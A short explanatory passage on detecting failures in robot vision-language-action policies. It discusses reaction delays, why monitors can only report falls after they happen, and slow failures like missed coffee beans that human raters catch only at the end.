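The pausing robot described earlier could need 0.7 seconds to react, which is too slow to catch a falling object. Even a monitor that checked every camera image could only report the fall, just as it could only report spilled coffee or a spoon pushed off a plate. To prevent these mistakes, a warning has to come before they happen, either from touch sensors that detect a weak grip or from a prediction of where the next block of actions will lead.

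Other failures are slow but hard to see. Coffee beans that miss the bowl take up little of the image, and the robot's movements can look the same as in a successful pour. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the VLA's internal values may therefore barely change. Some runs look fine until they reach the time limit. When people watched the recordings for *SAFE*, they marked many of these as failures only at the end, so a monitor that raises no alarm until then isn't doing worse than a person.
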